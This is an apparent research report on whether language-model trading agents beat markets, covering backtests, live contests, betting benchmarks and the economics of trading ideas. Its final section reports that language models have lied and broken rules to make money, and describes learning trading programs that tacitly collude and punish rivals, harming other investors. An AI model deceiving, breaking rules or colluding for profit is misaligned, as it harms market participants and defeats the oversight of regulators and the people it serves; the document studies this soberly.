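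In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) measured how much one model had memorised about past share prices. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its answers and the real movements was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The correlation fell to 0.25 for periods after the model's training data ended.

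Mistimed news can also make a strategy look better than it is. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so they let the strategy buy at the 16:00 price using results that weren't yet public. Wang tested a rule on 2026 data that bought a share for one day after a headline reported good results or a better outlook, and shorted it after a bad one. With headlines matched to prices by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade. When Wang matched the headlines by publication time and traded at the next opening price, the same rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

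If an account put all its money into each trade in turn, and every trade earned the average, $10,000 would become about $41,000 in the first test and about $7,400 in the second. The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close. Trades on those headlines seemed to earn 103 basis points each when matched by date, but lost 8.3 basis points each when matched by time.

Published research on trading agents rarely rules out such errors. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, and none fully dealt with the timing of information, the model's memory or trading costs. FinMem's developers chose the risk setting that had earned their agent the most during the test itself. A reproduction of another agent, TradingAgents, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after. Texas McCombs' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* cites a paper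 on this "profit mirage", which found that performance fell by half or more on data from outside the original test.

### A backtest without tomorrow's news

Wang built a backtest called rta-bench-1 to avoid these problems. Each agent starts with $100,000 and trades shares in 56 large American companies. After every fifth trading day, it receives prices, technical indicators and recent headlines, and replies with its orders. These go through at the next day's opening price, with realistic trading costs. The agent sees only headlines published before the market closed. Each period also has a "blind" version that hides company names and dates, so that the model is less likely to recognise the companies or the period.

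Six models made 91 runs through three periods. The table shows the range of the models' average returns in the blind runs, alongside the returns of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and of a simple trend-following rule.

| Period | S&P 500 fund | Trend rule | Six models | Average share of money in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, rising market | +12.1% | +19.0% | −0.6% to +8.1% | 57% |
| 2022, falling market | −18.6% | −5.9% | −8.4% to +1.4% | 44% |
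| 2020, crash and recovery | +17.2% | +67.4% | +0.9% to +25.4% | 49% |

All six models beat the fund in 2022, but they did so by keeping more than half their money out of stocks. To separate such effects from skill, Wang fitted an equation to each run's daily returns:

return above cash = alpha + a × market + b × size + c × growth + d × momentum + noise

The market term is the S&P 500 fund's return above cash. The other three are the extra returns of small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. The fitted numbers a, b, c and d measure how heavily the agent leaned towards each, and alpha is the part of its return that the four terms don't explain.

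No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a margin of error that just reaches zero. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return, counting gains and losses alike. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 25.4% in 2020, well ahead of the fund, mainly because it favoured growth stocks in a good year for them. Its alpha of 3.6% was too small to distinguish from luck.

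The agents' individual trades were no better. Wang replaced each stock an agent had bought or sold with a random stock from the same industry on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real agents did better than 54% of these random versions, while an agent without skill should on average do better than half. The shares they sold beat the market by 0.32% over the following week. In the 2020 crash, the agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak and 14% at the bottom, and they missed much of the recovery before buying back in.

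Every model that traded regularly favoured stocks with positive headlines, so the news clearly affected their trades. But two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or replaced them with ones about the wrong company.

These were small and mid-size models, not the strongest available, and they made decisions about once a week without tools or long-term memory. Pricing mistakes are also especially hard to find in the shares of big American companies, because so many professionals are looking for them.

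A test on Chinese stocks by researchers at Tsinghua University included more capable models and produced more impressive returns. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% while the Chinese index gained 36.9%. The test hid the companies' identities from the models. But Wang notes that the researchers found most of the agents' returns came from exposure to the market and to particular styles of stock.

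### Trials at live prices

A live trial can't leak future prices to the models. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, in which models trade real money without human intervention and anyone can check the results, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). In its first contest, in autumn 2025, six models each had $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Four lost money, including ChatGPT, which lost 63% of its stake, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

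Nof1 then ran four two-week contests in American technology stocks, giving each of eight models $10,000 per contest. Business Standard reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of the money, or over $100,000. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did best. In one contest it placed 158 trades, while Qwen placed 1,418 under the same instructions.

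Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, wrote in a post reproduced by ForkLog that Grok had gained 12% on average and made money in all four contests. If so, the other seven models were profitable in only two of their 28 attempts. But the contests took place in the same fortnight and in the same kind of shares, so one lucky view of technology stocks could have made money in all four. Azhang thinks language models "can’t really make money by themselves" and need elaborate supporting software. His firm sells software for building trading agents, so he has an interest in saying this, but its contest supports the first half of his claim.

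In almost any trading contest between AI models, at least one will make money. The blog Flat Circle counted 11 such contests, according to Business Standard. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model was profitable in only two. If eight models each have a 30% chance of making money by luck, at least one will do so 94% of the time.

Rankings also change quickly. Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, gave models imaginary money to trade at live prices for seven weeks from November 2025. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1%, while an S&P 500 fund gained 4.3%. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LIVEMACE*, ran five models for 30 days in spring 2026, in a basic set-up and in four others that each added a feature, such as long-term memory. In each of those four, pairs of models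 swapped places in the ranking at least 19 times. A seven-week lead like DeepSeek's is therefore weak evidence of an edge, especially when returns aren't adjusted for exposure.

The largest record comes from a company that built two trading platforms and admits that neither showed an edge. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts in which copies of one Qwen model traded their owners' real cryptocurrency for three weeks. The agents traded memecoins, which are tokens whose value depends almost entirely on their popularity. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. Fees explain part of the losses. Each trade cost 2.3%, so trading a whole account 30 times would halve it even if prices didn't change.

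The second platform ran from June to August 2026, mostly with imaginary money and much lower fees. Over four days in mid-August, its agents made money on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary human traders on the same exchange. Over the week ending 15 August, only 15% of the agents were in profit, compared with 53% of the human traders. The simulation favoured the agents because it ignored the effect of orders on prices, but they would have lost money even without fees.

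The agents' worst mistake was not lowering their leverage for more volatile assets. Barton and colleagues grouped 6,400 trades by how volatile the asset had been, and the median leverage was five to one in every group. The most volatile group was 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest, so its variance was about 32 times as high. If the expected return is the same, the continuous Kelly formula calls for about one thirty-second of the leverage. Making the agents calculate how far the price could fall before they lost their stake did not help. Agents that stated this distance lost their whole stake more often than those that did not.

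### Betting on football

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tests the same skills on football matches, which supply a long series of similar bets with clear results. Five models bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. They received decades of results and detailed player statistics, wrote their own forecasting software, and could update it after each of the 120 match days. Their objective was to make their money grow as fast as possible over the long run, which is the objective behind the Kelly criterion.

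Each of the five models played the season five times, and every model lost money on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 7.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11.2%, and the other three lost between 52% and 90%. Only 3 of the 25 runs ended in profit, and 6 ended with nothing. Grok 4.20, the winner of Alpha Arena, did so badly in an earlier version that Grady and colleagues left it out of the main results. Two of its three runs stopped before the season ended, and the third went bankrupt.

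The main problem was forecasting, since every model's probabilities were less accurate than the bookmakers' on the bets it chose. But the models also failed to act on their own analysis. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, wrote a correct function for calculating a cautious Kelly stake but never managed to use it. One of its runs ended when it accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. In one run, GPT-5.4 more sensibly concluded that it had no edge and bet pennies for the rest of the season, which is close to what Kelly's rule recommends for a bettor without an edge, namely betting nothing.

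KellyBench is a hard test because the bookmakers' odds include a margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor who picks at random loses about 5% of every pound staked. It also covers only one season. Still, the models could have done better with the same data. Experts from betting funds drew up a list of good practices to score the models against, and the best model earned only 26.5% of the points. Claude Opus 4.6's returns improved when Grady and colleagues showed it the list, but not when it was given a folder of more than 30 research papers.

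### Funds that add their own data and staff

Medallion and XTX show that a machine can trade profitably when a firm supplies secret methods, good data and fast execution. It is harder to say how much the newest machine-learning funds contribute. Bridgewater's AIA Labs fund gained about 11% in 2025, while the S&P 500 returned about 18% including dividends and cash earned about 4%. The fund's alpha depends on its exposure to the stock market, which can't be worked out from that return alone. Its alpha was about 7% if it had no market exposure, and about −7% if it moved one for one with the market.

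Business Standard reports that language models already read news for quantitative funds and draft memos at hedge funds, but that firms still want a person involved when real money is at stake. Intelligent Alpha has a fund driven by language models. It also tests how well models predict company earnings from filings, analysts' forecasts and a few web searches. In the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT predicted the direction of earnings correctly 68% of the time, the best result so far. Doug Clinton, who runs the firm, says the models tend to improve with every release.

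A fund may also find a model useful for carrying out a strategy that people have already tested. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash whenever markets looked uncertain, it followed the rule well, and the share of its money in stocks fell by 30 percentage points. But none of the rules Wang tried improved its choice of stocks. The three models Wang tested were also more cautious than a wealth-maximiser would be, as none of them borrowed when given an account that allowed it.

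### Why good forecasters can still lose money

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In a separate comparison that summer, a team of the ten best bots statistically tied with a team of ten professional forecasters (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). It seems odd that systems this good at predicting events are so bad at making money from them.

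The explanation is that an AI can beat other forecasters in a contest without beating the market price, which it must do to profit from trading. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a bill becomes law, and the true chance is 70%. An AI estimates 65%, which is closer than a human expert's 60%, but the contract trades at 68 cents. Because the AI's estimate is below the price, it pays 32 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the bill fails. That contract is worth only 30 cents on average, so the AI loses an average of 2 cents per contract. If it had estimated 68%, it would have had no reason to trade.

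Grady and colleagues give the general rule for someone who stakes money in proportion to their own probabilities and pays no bookmaker's margin:

growth per bet = D(truth, market) − D(truth, forecast)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The account grows only if the forecast is closer to the truth than the market is. In the example, the market's divergence from the truth is 0.0009 and the forecast's is 0.0056, so the account shrinks by about 0.5% per bet.

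A forecaster can lose money even when it correctly spots a mispriced contract, because it may bet too much. If the contract had traded at 72 cents, the opposite one would have cost 28 cents and been worth 30. The AI would have been right to buy it, but would have valued it at 35 cents. The Kelly stake based on that estimate is 9.7% of the account, while the correct stake is 2.8%. Repeatedly betting three and a half times the correct amount shrinks the account in the long run, even though each bet is profitable on average.

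Speed also matters, because an agent that interprets a company's results perfectly but trades the next morning is mostly too late. In a sample of ten large companies, Wang found that shares moved an average of 0.40% in the direction of news about earnings or outlook within roughly the first hour. Any later movement was too small to measure reliably.

Finally, anyone can rent the same model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* names the trading firm Jump and the hedge fund Balyasny among the users of Claude Fable 5.2, so an amateur subscriber gains no advantage over them. Copies of a model may also all make the same trade at once. On the first of the two platforms that Barton and colleagues describe, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. An agent that bought late in that hour paid a price that earlier buyers had pushed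 up. Copies of a model do not always behave the same way, though. In Wang's backtest, runs of the same model in the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

### What the trials cannot show

The trials are much better at ruling out a large edge than a small one. In Wang's backtest, the standard error of one run's alpha was about 7.2 percentage points a year. An agent with a true alpha of 2% a year would have to trade for about 52 years before its alpha reached twice its standard error. Pooling thousands of trades narrows the uncertainty, but the average result per trade could still have been anywhere from −0.30% to +0.09%. An edge as small as Robert Mercer's, about 0.03%, is within that range, but an agent that decides once a week cannot make enough trades to get rich from it.

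None of these trials included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. Evidence from earlier models is mixed on whether models with greater general ability trade better. In KellyBench, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the only models that never went bankrupt. But Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 trailed models with lower scores on general tests. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations with several leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of the models' decisions.

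Public trials also give the agents worse data and slower execution than professionals have. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same agents to do better inside a good hedge fund. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, writes in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* (2026) that the results of public trading bots look random so far, partly because professional traders' most useful techniques are never published for models to learn from. He still thinks agents might come to replicate a fund's whole process, and that outsiders might manage it first because established funds are slow to abandon methods that work.

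Anyone who beats the market with an AI model will have good reason to keep quiet, since publicity attracts imitators. Failures are therefore overrepresented in the public record, and a private system with an edge may already exist. But a modest success is far easier to hide than an enormous one. Reporters found out what Hudson River and Citadel Securities earn, and if a system made hundreds of billions of dollars a year, the traders losing money to it would notice.

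## Is the money in the trading idea or in the tool that carries it out?

Anyone can tell a machine to make money, but that general idea is worth nothing by itself because it doesn't specify what to buy. Thousands of people have already given some version of it to AI agents, and in the trials so far most of those agents lost money.

A trading idea is specific knowledge about how prices will move. Suppose someone notices that when oil gets more expensive overnight, a certain airline's shares open too high and fall by 0.5% before noon. This knowledge is worth money only while few other people have it. A trading tool is the system of models, data, capital and market access that finds such ideas and carries them out. A tool costs far more to build than a single idea costs to find, but it can keep finding new ideas after the old ones stop making money.

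### Why ideas are hard to sell

The person who noticed the airline pattern might try to sell it to a hedge fund. The fund will want to know what the pattern is before it pays, but once it knows, it doesn't need to pay. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described this paradox for information in general. Even an honest buyer who pays can then pass the information on at almost no cost, which leaves the seller with nothing to sell. A patent wouldn't help much, since applying for one means publishing the idea.

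Arrow suggests that buyers who can't inspect information may pay according to what similar information has been worth to them before. Hedge funds rely on something like this. Investors look at a fund's past returns, put in money and take a share of the profits without learning how the fund trades.

The paradox is also weaker for a tool than for an idea, because an inventor can let a buyer check the tool's forecasts against prices for several months without showing the code. Months won't be enough if the tool trades rarely and its edge is small, but a buyer can judge a tool that makes thousands of separate forecasts a day much sooner. The buyer should still ask why the inventor would sell the tool instead of trading with it.

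### Trading on what nobody else knows

The owner of a trading idea can trade on it instead of selling it. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that people might profit from in this way. Discovery means finding a fact that would otherwise stay hidden, such as the melting point of a new alloy. Foreknowledge means learning early what everyone will see in due course, such as next year's weather. Most trading ideas are foreknowledge because they predict something everyone will soon be able to see, such as the airline's share price at noon.

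Hirshleifer's main example is a village economy that trades only corn. Each person has wealth worth 200 bushels. A contract that pays one bushel next year, but only if the harvest is good, costs 0.3 bushels today. Someone who secretly learns that the harvest will be good can put all 200 bushels into 667 of these contracts and then announce the news. The price rises to 0.5 bushels, which makes the contracts worth 333 bushels. Nobody has grown any more corn, so the whole gain of 133 bushels comes from other people. If farmers still have time to change what they plant, they benefit from the news once it is public, but the speculator's profit can be far larger than that benefit.

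Hirshleifer's historical example is Eli Whitney, who in 1794 patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds. Whitney and his partners spent years and a good deal of money suing people who copied it, with little success. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney could also have profited by betting on the gin's effects. He knew before anyone else that cotton was about to become much easier to process, which would obviously affect the price of cotton, the land where it would grow, the firms that stored and shipped it, and competing producers of wool. Other people probably did make such bets, though apparently not Whitney.

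Hirshleifer also explains why the bets might have disappointed Whitney. He could stake only what he owned, and he would have had trouble convincing richer people to join him without giving the secret away. He also couldn't be sure of the result, because a war or a bad harvest might have moved the price of cotton the other way.

A narrow trading AI bets on price changes, as Eli Whitney could have done with cotton, but it doesn't invent anything like the cotton gin. It is unclear whether its trading benefits anyone else. The economist Arnold Kling, reviewing Zuckerman's history of Renaissance for Econlib, notes that the firm holds its positions for a few days at most, which is too short for its trades to help farmers decide what to plant. Its staff thought they were helping by making it easier for other investors to buy and sell. Kling accepts that this has some value, but suspects that much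 of the spending on faster computers only moves money from one trader to another.

### What sharing does to an idea

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) provides the standard model of what secret knowledge is worth. An informed trader knows what a share will turn out to be worth, and noise traders buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the total of everyone's orders and set the price at their best estimate of the share's value given that total. Competition keeps the market makers' average profit at zero, so the informed trader's profit comes from the noise traders, whose random orders also hide the informed trader's orders.

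Suppose the share trades at $50 and the informed trader knows that it is worth $51. In this market an error of $1 is typical, and the noise traders typically buy or sell 100,000 shares more than they do of the opposite. Under those conditions every 1,000 shares bought raises the price by half a cent. If the informed trader buys x shares,

expected profit = x × (1 − 0.000005x)

which is highest at 100,000 shares. The price then rises to $50.50 on average, and the trader expects to make $50,000. With twice as much noise trading the profit would double, because the trader could buy twice as many shares without moving the price any further.

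Now suppose that N traders all know the same thing and each tries to earn as much as possible. According to Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*,

total profit = typical error × typical noise orders × √N / (N + 1)

| Traders with the idea | Error left in the price | Total profit | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | 33% | $47,100 | $23,600 |
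| 10 | 9% | $28,700 | $2,900 |
| 100 | 1% | $9,900 | $99 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | $3,200 | $3 |

Ten holders together earn about 57% of what a single holder would, or about 6% each. They buy about 316,000 shares in total, which pushes the price to about $50.91 and leaves a profit of nine cents a share. All ten would earn more if everyone bought less, but none of them gains by holding back alone. The other 43% of the single holder's profit stays with the noise traders, who now trade at fairer prices.

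These figures are based on Kyle's model, in which price impact is proportional to order size. Under the square-root law, with the same volatility and daily volume, ten identical traders who all buy at once together earn about 29% of what one trader would earn alone. The exact loss depends on the model, but it is large in both.

Latecomers gain even less when rivals use up a trading secret quickly. A trader who alone knows a secret can spread purchases over many rounds of trading, so the price adjusts slowly. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that rivals who share a secret rush to trade on it, and the price reflects most of the information very quickly.

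Competition reduces traders' profits less when they make different mistakes. Suppose ten traders each estimate the true value with a separate random error, whose variance is 3.5 times that of the value. By Dridi and Germain's formula, together they earn about 75% of what a single, perfectly informed trader would, compared with 57% if they all knew the true value. Poor information makes each trader more cautious, so the price reflects less of what they know. The mathematics gets much harder when they trade repeatedly and learn from one another's orders. One well-known version of that model dates from 1996, but the first proof that it has an equilibrium came in July 2026, in Choi and Larsen's *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*.

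There is an exception to the rule that rivals reduce one another's profits. *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty* (Banerjee and Malikov, 2025) shows that if traders are sufficiently unsure how volatile noise trading will be, one competing trader can expect to earn more than an entire group that acts together. But this result applies to rivals who already have the same information, so it gives nobody a reason to share a good idea with strangers.

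Real trading ideas earn less once people share them, though the drop is smaller than in the model. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 patterns that academic studies had found to predict share returns. Outside the period originally studied, returns were 26% lower, and some or all of that drop was because the original results were partly luck. After publication, returns were 58% lower than in the original studies. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further 32 points to investors who had read the research. On average, a pattern that earned 10% a year in the original study would have earned 7.4% in new data and 4.2% after publication.

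Publication therefore removed about 43% of what was left of these patterns, whereas in Kyle's model a single well-informed trader removes half of a pricing error and ten remove nearly all of it. One likely reason the patterns persisted is that they were risky or expensive to trade on. McLean and Pontiff found that returns were higher in shares that are hard to trade and whose prices move erratically for company-specific reasons. Returns fell most for the patterns that had earned the most in the original studies.

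### Who profits from an invention

A secret idea still earns nothing until somebody carries it out. In the example, buying 100,000 shares at about $50 each costs about $5 million. A person with $200,000 can buy only 4,000 shares and make at most $4,000. The same idea is worth more than twelve times as much to a firm with enough capital. Whitney also had too little capital to make full use of his idea.

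*Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986) explains why inventors so often earn little while their customers and imitators do well. To make money from an invention, a business also needs complementary assets, such as factories, sales staff and repair shops. When an invention is easy to copy, the profit may go to whoever owns those assets. Teece's later paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, returns to this argument with the example of the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI developed and which was the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. EMI brought the scanner to America in 1973, lost the lead to other companies within six years and had left the business by the eighth year.

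The complementary assets for a trading idea are data, capital, speed and access to markets, including brokers who will lend. Tax arrangements can also count. Kling describes how Renaissance's Medallion fund used contracts called basket options so that profits from trades lasting days qualified for the long-term tax rate of 20% instead of 39.5%. At those rates, Renaissance kept $80 of every $100 it made, while a rival with the same idea would have kept $60.50. The American tax authority later ruled the arrangement improper, and Renaissance contested the ruling.

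Trading firms have one big advantage over EMI. Teece observes that a company can rely on secrecy only if it can sell its product without revealing how it works, as Coca-Cola does with its syrup. A trading firm has no product for competitors to buy and take apart, so they can see only the firm's effect on prices. Arrow notes that using information always reveals some of it, but other people can tell from a jump in the airline's share price only that somebody is buying, not why.

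The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. This figure is a poor guide to what a trader can keep, and is more relevant to a company that builds a tool and lets others use it. An inventor earns a share of the benefit to other people, whereas a trader's profit comes out of other people's accounts and can exceed any benefit to them.

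### Sell it, rent it out or keep it

If an inventor's tool found one idea like the $51 share every trading day, a sole user with enough capital would make about $12.5 million a year.

Selling the tool outright to one firm could in principle bring in nearly as much. If the firm expects the tool to work for five years, it might pay up to $62.5 million, ignoring interest. But the firm would have to believe the inventor hasn't kept a copy, because a second user would cut its profit by more than half.

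Renting the tool out would earn the inventor less than trading alone, even if the fees took all of the customers' profits. Ten customers receiving the same forecasts would make $7.2 million a year between them, and a thousand would make about $790,000. A trading robot that anyone can rent for $50 a month is therefore unlikely to have much of an edge, or to keep it for long if it does.

Keeping the tool secret is best for an inventor who can afford to trade. One who can't may use investors' money and take, say, 20% of the profits. That gives the inventor $10,000 from each idea that earns $50,000, compared with at most $4,000 from trading their own $200,000. A shortage of capital is also temporary for the owner of a tool. Unlike Whitney, who had one idea and could have bet on it only once, the owner can keep reinvesting the profits, and could turn $200,000 into $5 million in about a year.

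Renaissance followed roughly this path with Medallion, which took outside money in its early years.

### When an AI company owns the model

A trader who uses a language model usually rents the most sophisticated part of the tool from an AI company, which rents the same model to thousands of others.

If a thousand subscribers used the model in the example and traded identically, each would make about $790 a year, so the AI company could charge each of them no more than that. The main winners would be noise traders, including ordinary savers, who would keep nearly all of the $12.5 million, most of them without ever knowing it. The AI company would have to make its money from customers who use the model for other things.

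Subscribers don't have to trade identically, because they can give the model different data and ask it different questions. Dridi and Germain's result suggests that more profit remains if their errors differ. But copies of one model may still act alike, as in the rush into a single token that Barton and colleagues recorded. A subscriber's advantage has to come from what they add to the model, and professional firms have much more to add. When everyone can rent the same model, Teece's argument implies that the profit will go to the owners of scarce data, fast connections and large amounts of capital. Cheap access to AI could therefore make the biggest trading firms richer.

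The AI company may still have some hold over those firms. Teece describes how inventors in the petrochemical industry license a process but keep making the catalyst themselves. Customers can analyse the catalyst and still not work out how to produce it, and if they break the contract, the inventor can stop supplying it and perhaps force the plant to close. AI companies often do something similar when they provide a model's answers without handing over the model. But for now, a trading firm that dislikes one company's terms can go to another, or train its own forecasting models as XTX does. If one model were far better than the rest, its owner could demand a large share of the profits.

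An AI company could also trade with a new model before releasing it. In the example, three months of exclusive use would bring in about $3.1 million, nearly four times the most it could collect from a thousand identical traders in a year. This would rarely be worthwhile for a general model, because it would also delay the much larger income from other customers. It makes more sense for a model that is good only at trading, which is also the kind the public is least likely to hear about.

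### Can a tool stay ahead?

A tool can concentrate wealth for much longer than an idea can, because it replaces ideas as they fade. Suppose an idea earns $1 million in its first year and 40% less in each year after that. Its owner will collect $2.5 million in total. A tool that finds 20 such ideas every year will earn $20 million in the first year and eventually settle at $50 million a year, since

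yearly income = new ideas per year × first-year profit / yearly rate of decay

If the tool stopped finding ideas, its income would fall below $4 million within five years. Almost all of its value therefore comes from finding new ideas, and someone who stole the current list would get only the remaining income from existing ones.

Larger firms have an advantage in searching for trading ideas. Arrow points out that a piece of information costs the same to produce however much its owner uses it. A firm with $1 billion to trade can therefore spread the cost of a discovery over far more profit than a firm with $1 million, until the discovery reaches its capacity. He also notes that a large company with many research projects in effect insures itself, because some will succeed when others fail. Small firms can't afford as many failures. A large firm can then spend its profits on more data and computers,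 which could give it the kind of lasting lead that Foucault described.

A tool is also harder to copy than an idea. Much of what makes it work is what Teece calls tacit knowledge, which is unwritten and learned by working with people who have it. If the tool combines a thousand weak signals, a rival who learns one of them gains very little.

But the people who understand the tool can leave. Arrow says that information spreads partly through staff moving between firms, and he doubts that the law can do much about it, because it is hard to define which knowledge belongs to whom. A firm can pay people to stay, as Jane Street may be doing, but then part of the profit goes to them rather than to the firm's owners.

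Secrecy also doesn't protect against a rival who finds the same pattern independently. This is likely to happen more often if many firms search the same data with similar models. In the example, if competition raises the rate of decay from 40% to 80% a year, income falls from $50 million to $25 million. If rivals also get to half of the ideas first, income falls to $12.5 million.

Low profits may not keep rivals away, because each can believe that its own tool is the best. Hirshleifer compares this to a horse race that costs $100 to stage, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. If several owners each expect to win $90 by betting on their own horse, they will agree to share the cost of the race. AI makes it cheaper to enter the market, since agents can now write much of the software and test many of the ideas. But the leading firms can use the same agents and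 have better data to give them.

Medallion's record shows that a tool's lead can erode slowly enough to last more than thirty years. But no firm has yet used such a lead to shut the others out. Jane Street, Hudson River and Citadel Securities all had record years at the same time, using tools they had built separately.

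## Could the system earn more by manipulating prices, colluding or breaking rules?

The profit limits in the earlier sections assume that a trading system competes with its rivals, treats its effect on prices only as a cost, and obeys the law. A machine told only to maximise wealth has no reason to do any of this if something else pays better. In simulations, trading programs have learned to stop competing without being told to, and language models have lied and broken rules to make money. The creator's gain depends on how large the extra profit is and whether exchanges, courts and lenders let the creator keep it.

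### Why rivals might hold back

Traders with the same idea lose part of its profit by competing with each other. Suppose two traders know that the share from the earlier example is worth $51. It trades at $50, and its price rises by half a cent for every 1,000 shares bought.

| What the two traders do | Shares bought by each | Final price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 66,700 | $50.67 | $22,200 |
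| Both hold back | 50,000 | $50.50 | $25,000 |
| One breaks ranks | 75,000 and 50,000 | $50.63 | $28,100 and $18,800 |

Each trader earns 12.5% more when both hold back than when they compete. But either can then gain another $3,100 by competing while the other holds back, so something has to deter them. People who collude usually make a secret agreement, which is illegal, but punishment can also work. If cheating leads to two rounds of full competition, the cheater gains $3,100 once and then loses about $5,600.

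In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) extended Kyle's model of informed trading to test whether learning programs would find such an arrangement by themselves. In each round, two speculators know the value of a new asset, and each places an order without seeing the other's. The model also includes the usual noise traders and a group of investors who ignore the news and buy more when the price is low. The market maker has to learn from past data what the orders reveal about the asset's value.

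Each speculator is a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error. It keeps a table with an estimate of how much each possible order will earn in the long run in each situation. A situation consists of the asset's value now and the price and value in the previous round. With 15 order sizes and 3,100 situations, the table has 46,500 entries. After each round the program updates one of them:

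new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

If the old estimate is 100, the order earns 10 and the best estimate for the next situation is 110, the new estimate is 100.145. At first the program mostly chooses orders at random, then gradually switches to those with the highest estimates. It can't send messages and has no information about its rival.

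Dou and colleagues measured the outcome by comparing profits with two benchmarks:

collusion index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under full competition and 1 if the speculators act as a single firm. With little noise trading, it averaged about 0.75, and the programs earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. The index was also high with a lot of noise trading, but lower at moderate levels.

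### Punishment and bad luck

The programs held back for different reasons in quiet and noisy markets. In a quiet market, the last price shows fairly reliably whether both programs held back, and they learned to punish each other for not doing so. Dou and colleagues showed this by pushing the price away from its normal level after the programs finished learning. A tiny push had no effect. After a larger push, both programs traded aggressively in the next round, by about the same amount regardless of the push's size, and more mildly in the round after that. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

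Nobody designed this punishment. Early in training, aggressive orders look best to each program because its rival is still trading at random. Once both programs trade aggressively, they earn less, and their estimates for aggressive orders fall. Eventually small orders look better in rounds that follow a moderate price movement. Aggressive orders still look best after a large movement, so if one program abandons small orders and moves the price sharply, a round of competition follows.

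In a noisy market, the price reveals too little about the rival's order for punishment to work. The programs still held back there because both learned to undervalue large orders. A large order loses a lot of money if noise traders happen to push the price the same way. The program then lowers its estimate of that order's profit and rarely tries it again, so the estimate stays too low. When good luck makes a large order look too profitable, the program keeps using it and soon corrects the estimate. Over time, both programs become too cautious, and each benefits from the other's caution.

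Dou and colleagues call these two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". The second could let a creator whose system lacks the bias take a larger share of the profit from rivals that have it. When the researchers forced one program to place a larger order in the noisy market, that program earned more and its rival didn't react.

Other investors lose from both kinds of collusion. In the example, the price stops 50 cents short of the share's true value if the traders hold back and 33 cents short if they compete. In the simulations, collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid. In the quiet market, almost all the speculators' profits came from the investors who ignore the news.

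### From simulations to real markets

The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round per second during American trading hours, this would take between three and 8,500 years. Firms can train their programs in a simulated market first, but rivals in the real market may behave quite differently. Newer algorithms also learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that programs that set product prices could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. Punishment made a one-round price cut unprofitable in 36% of the simulations.

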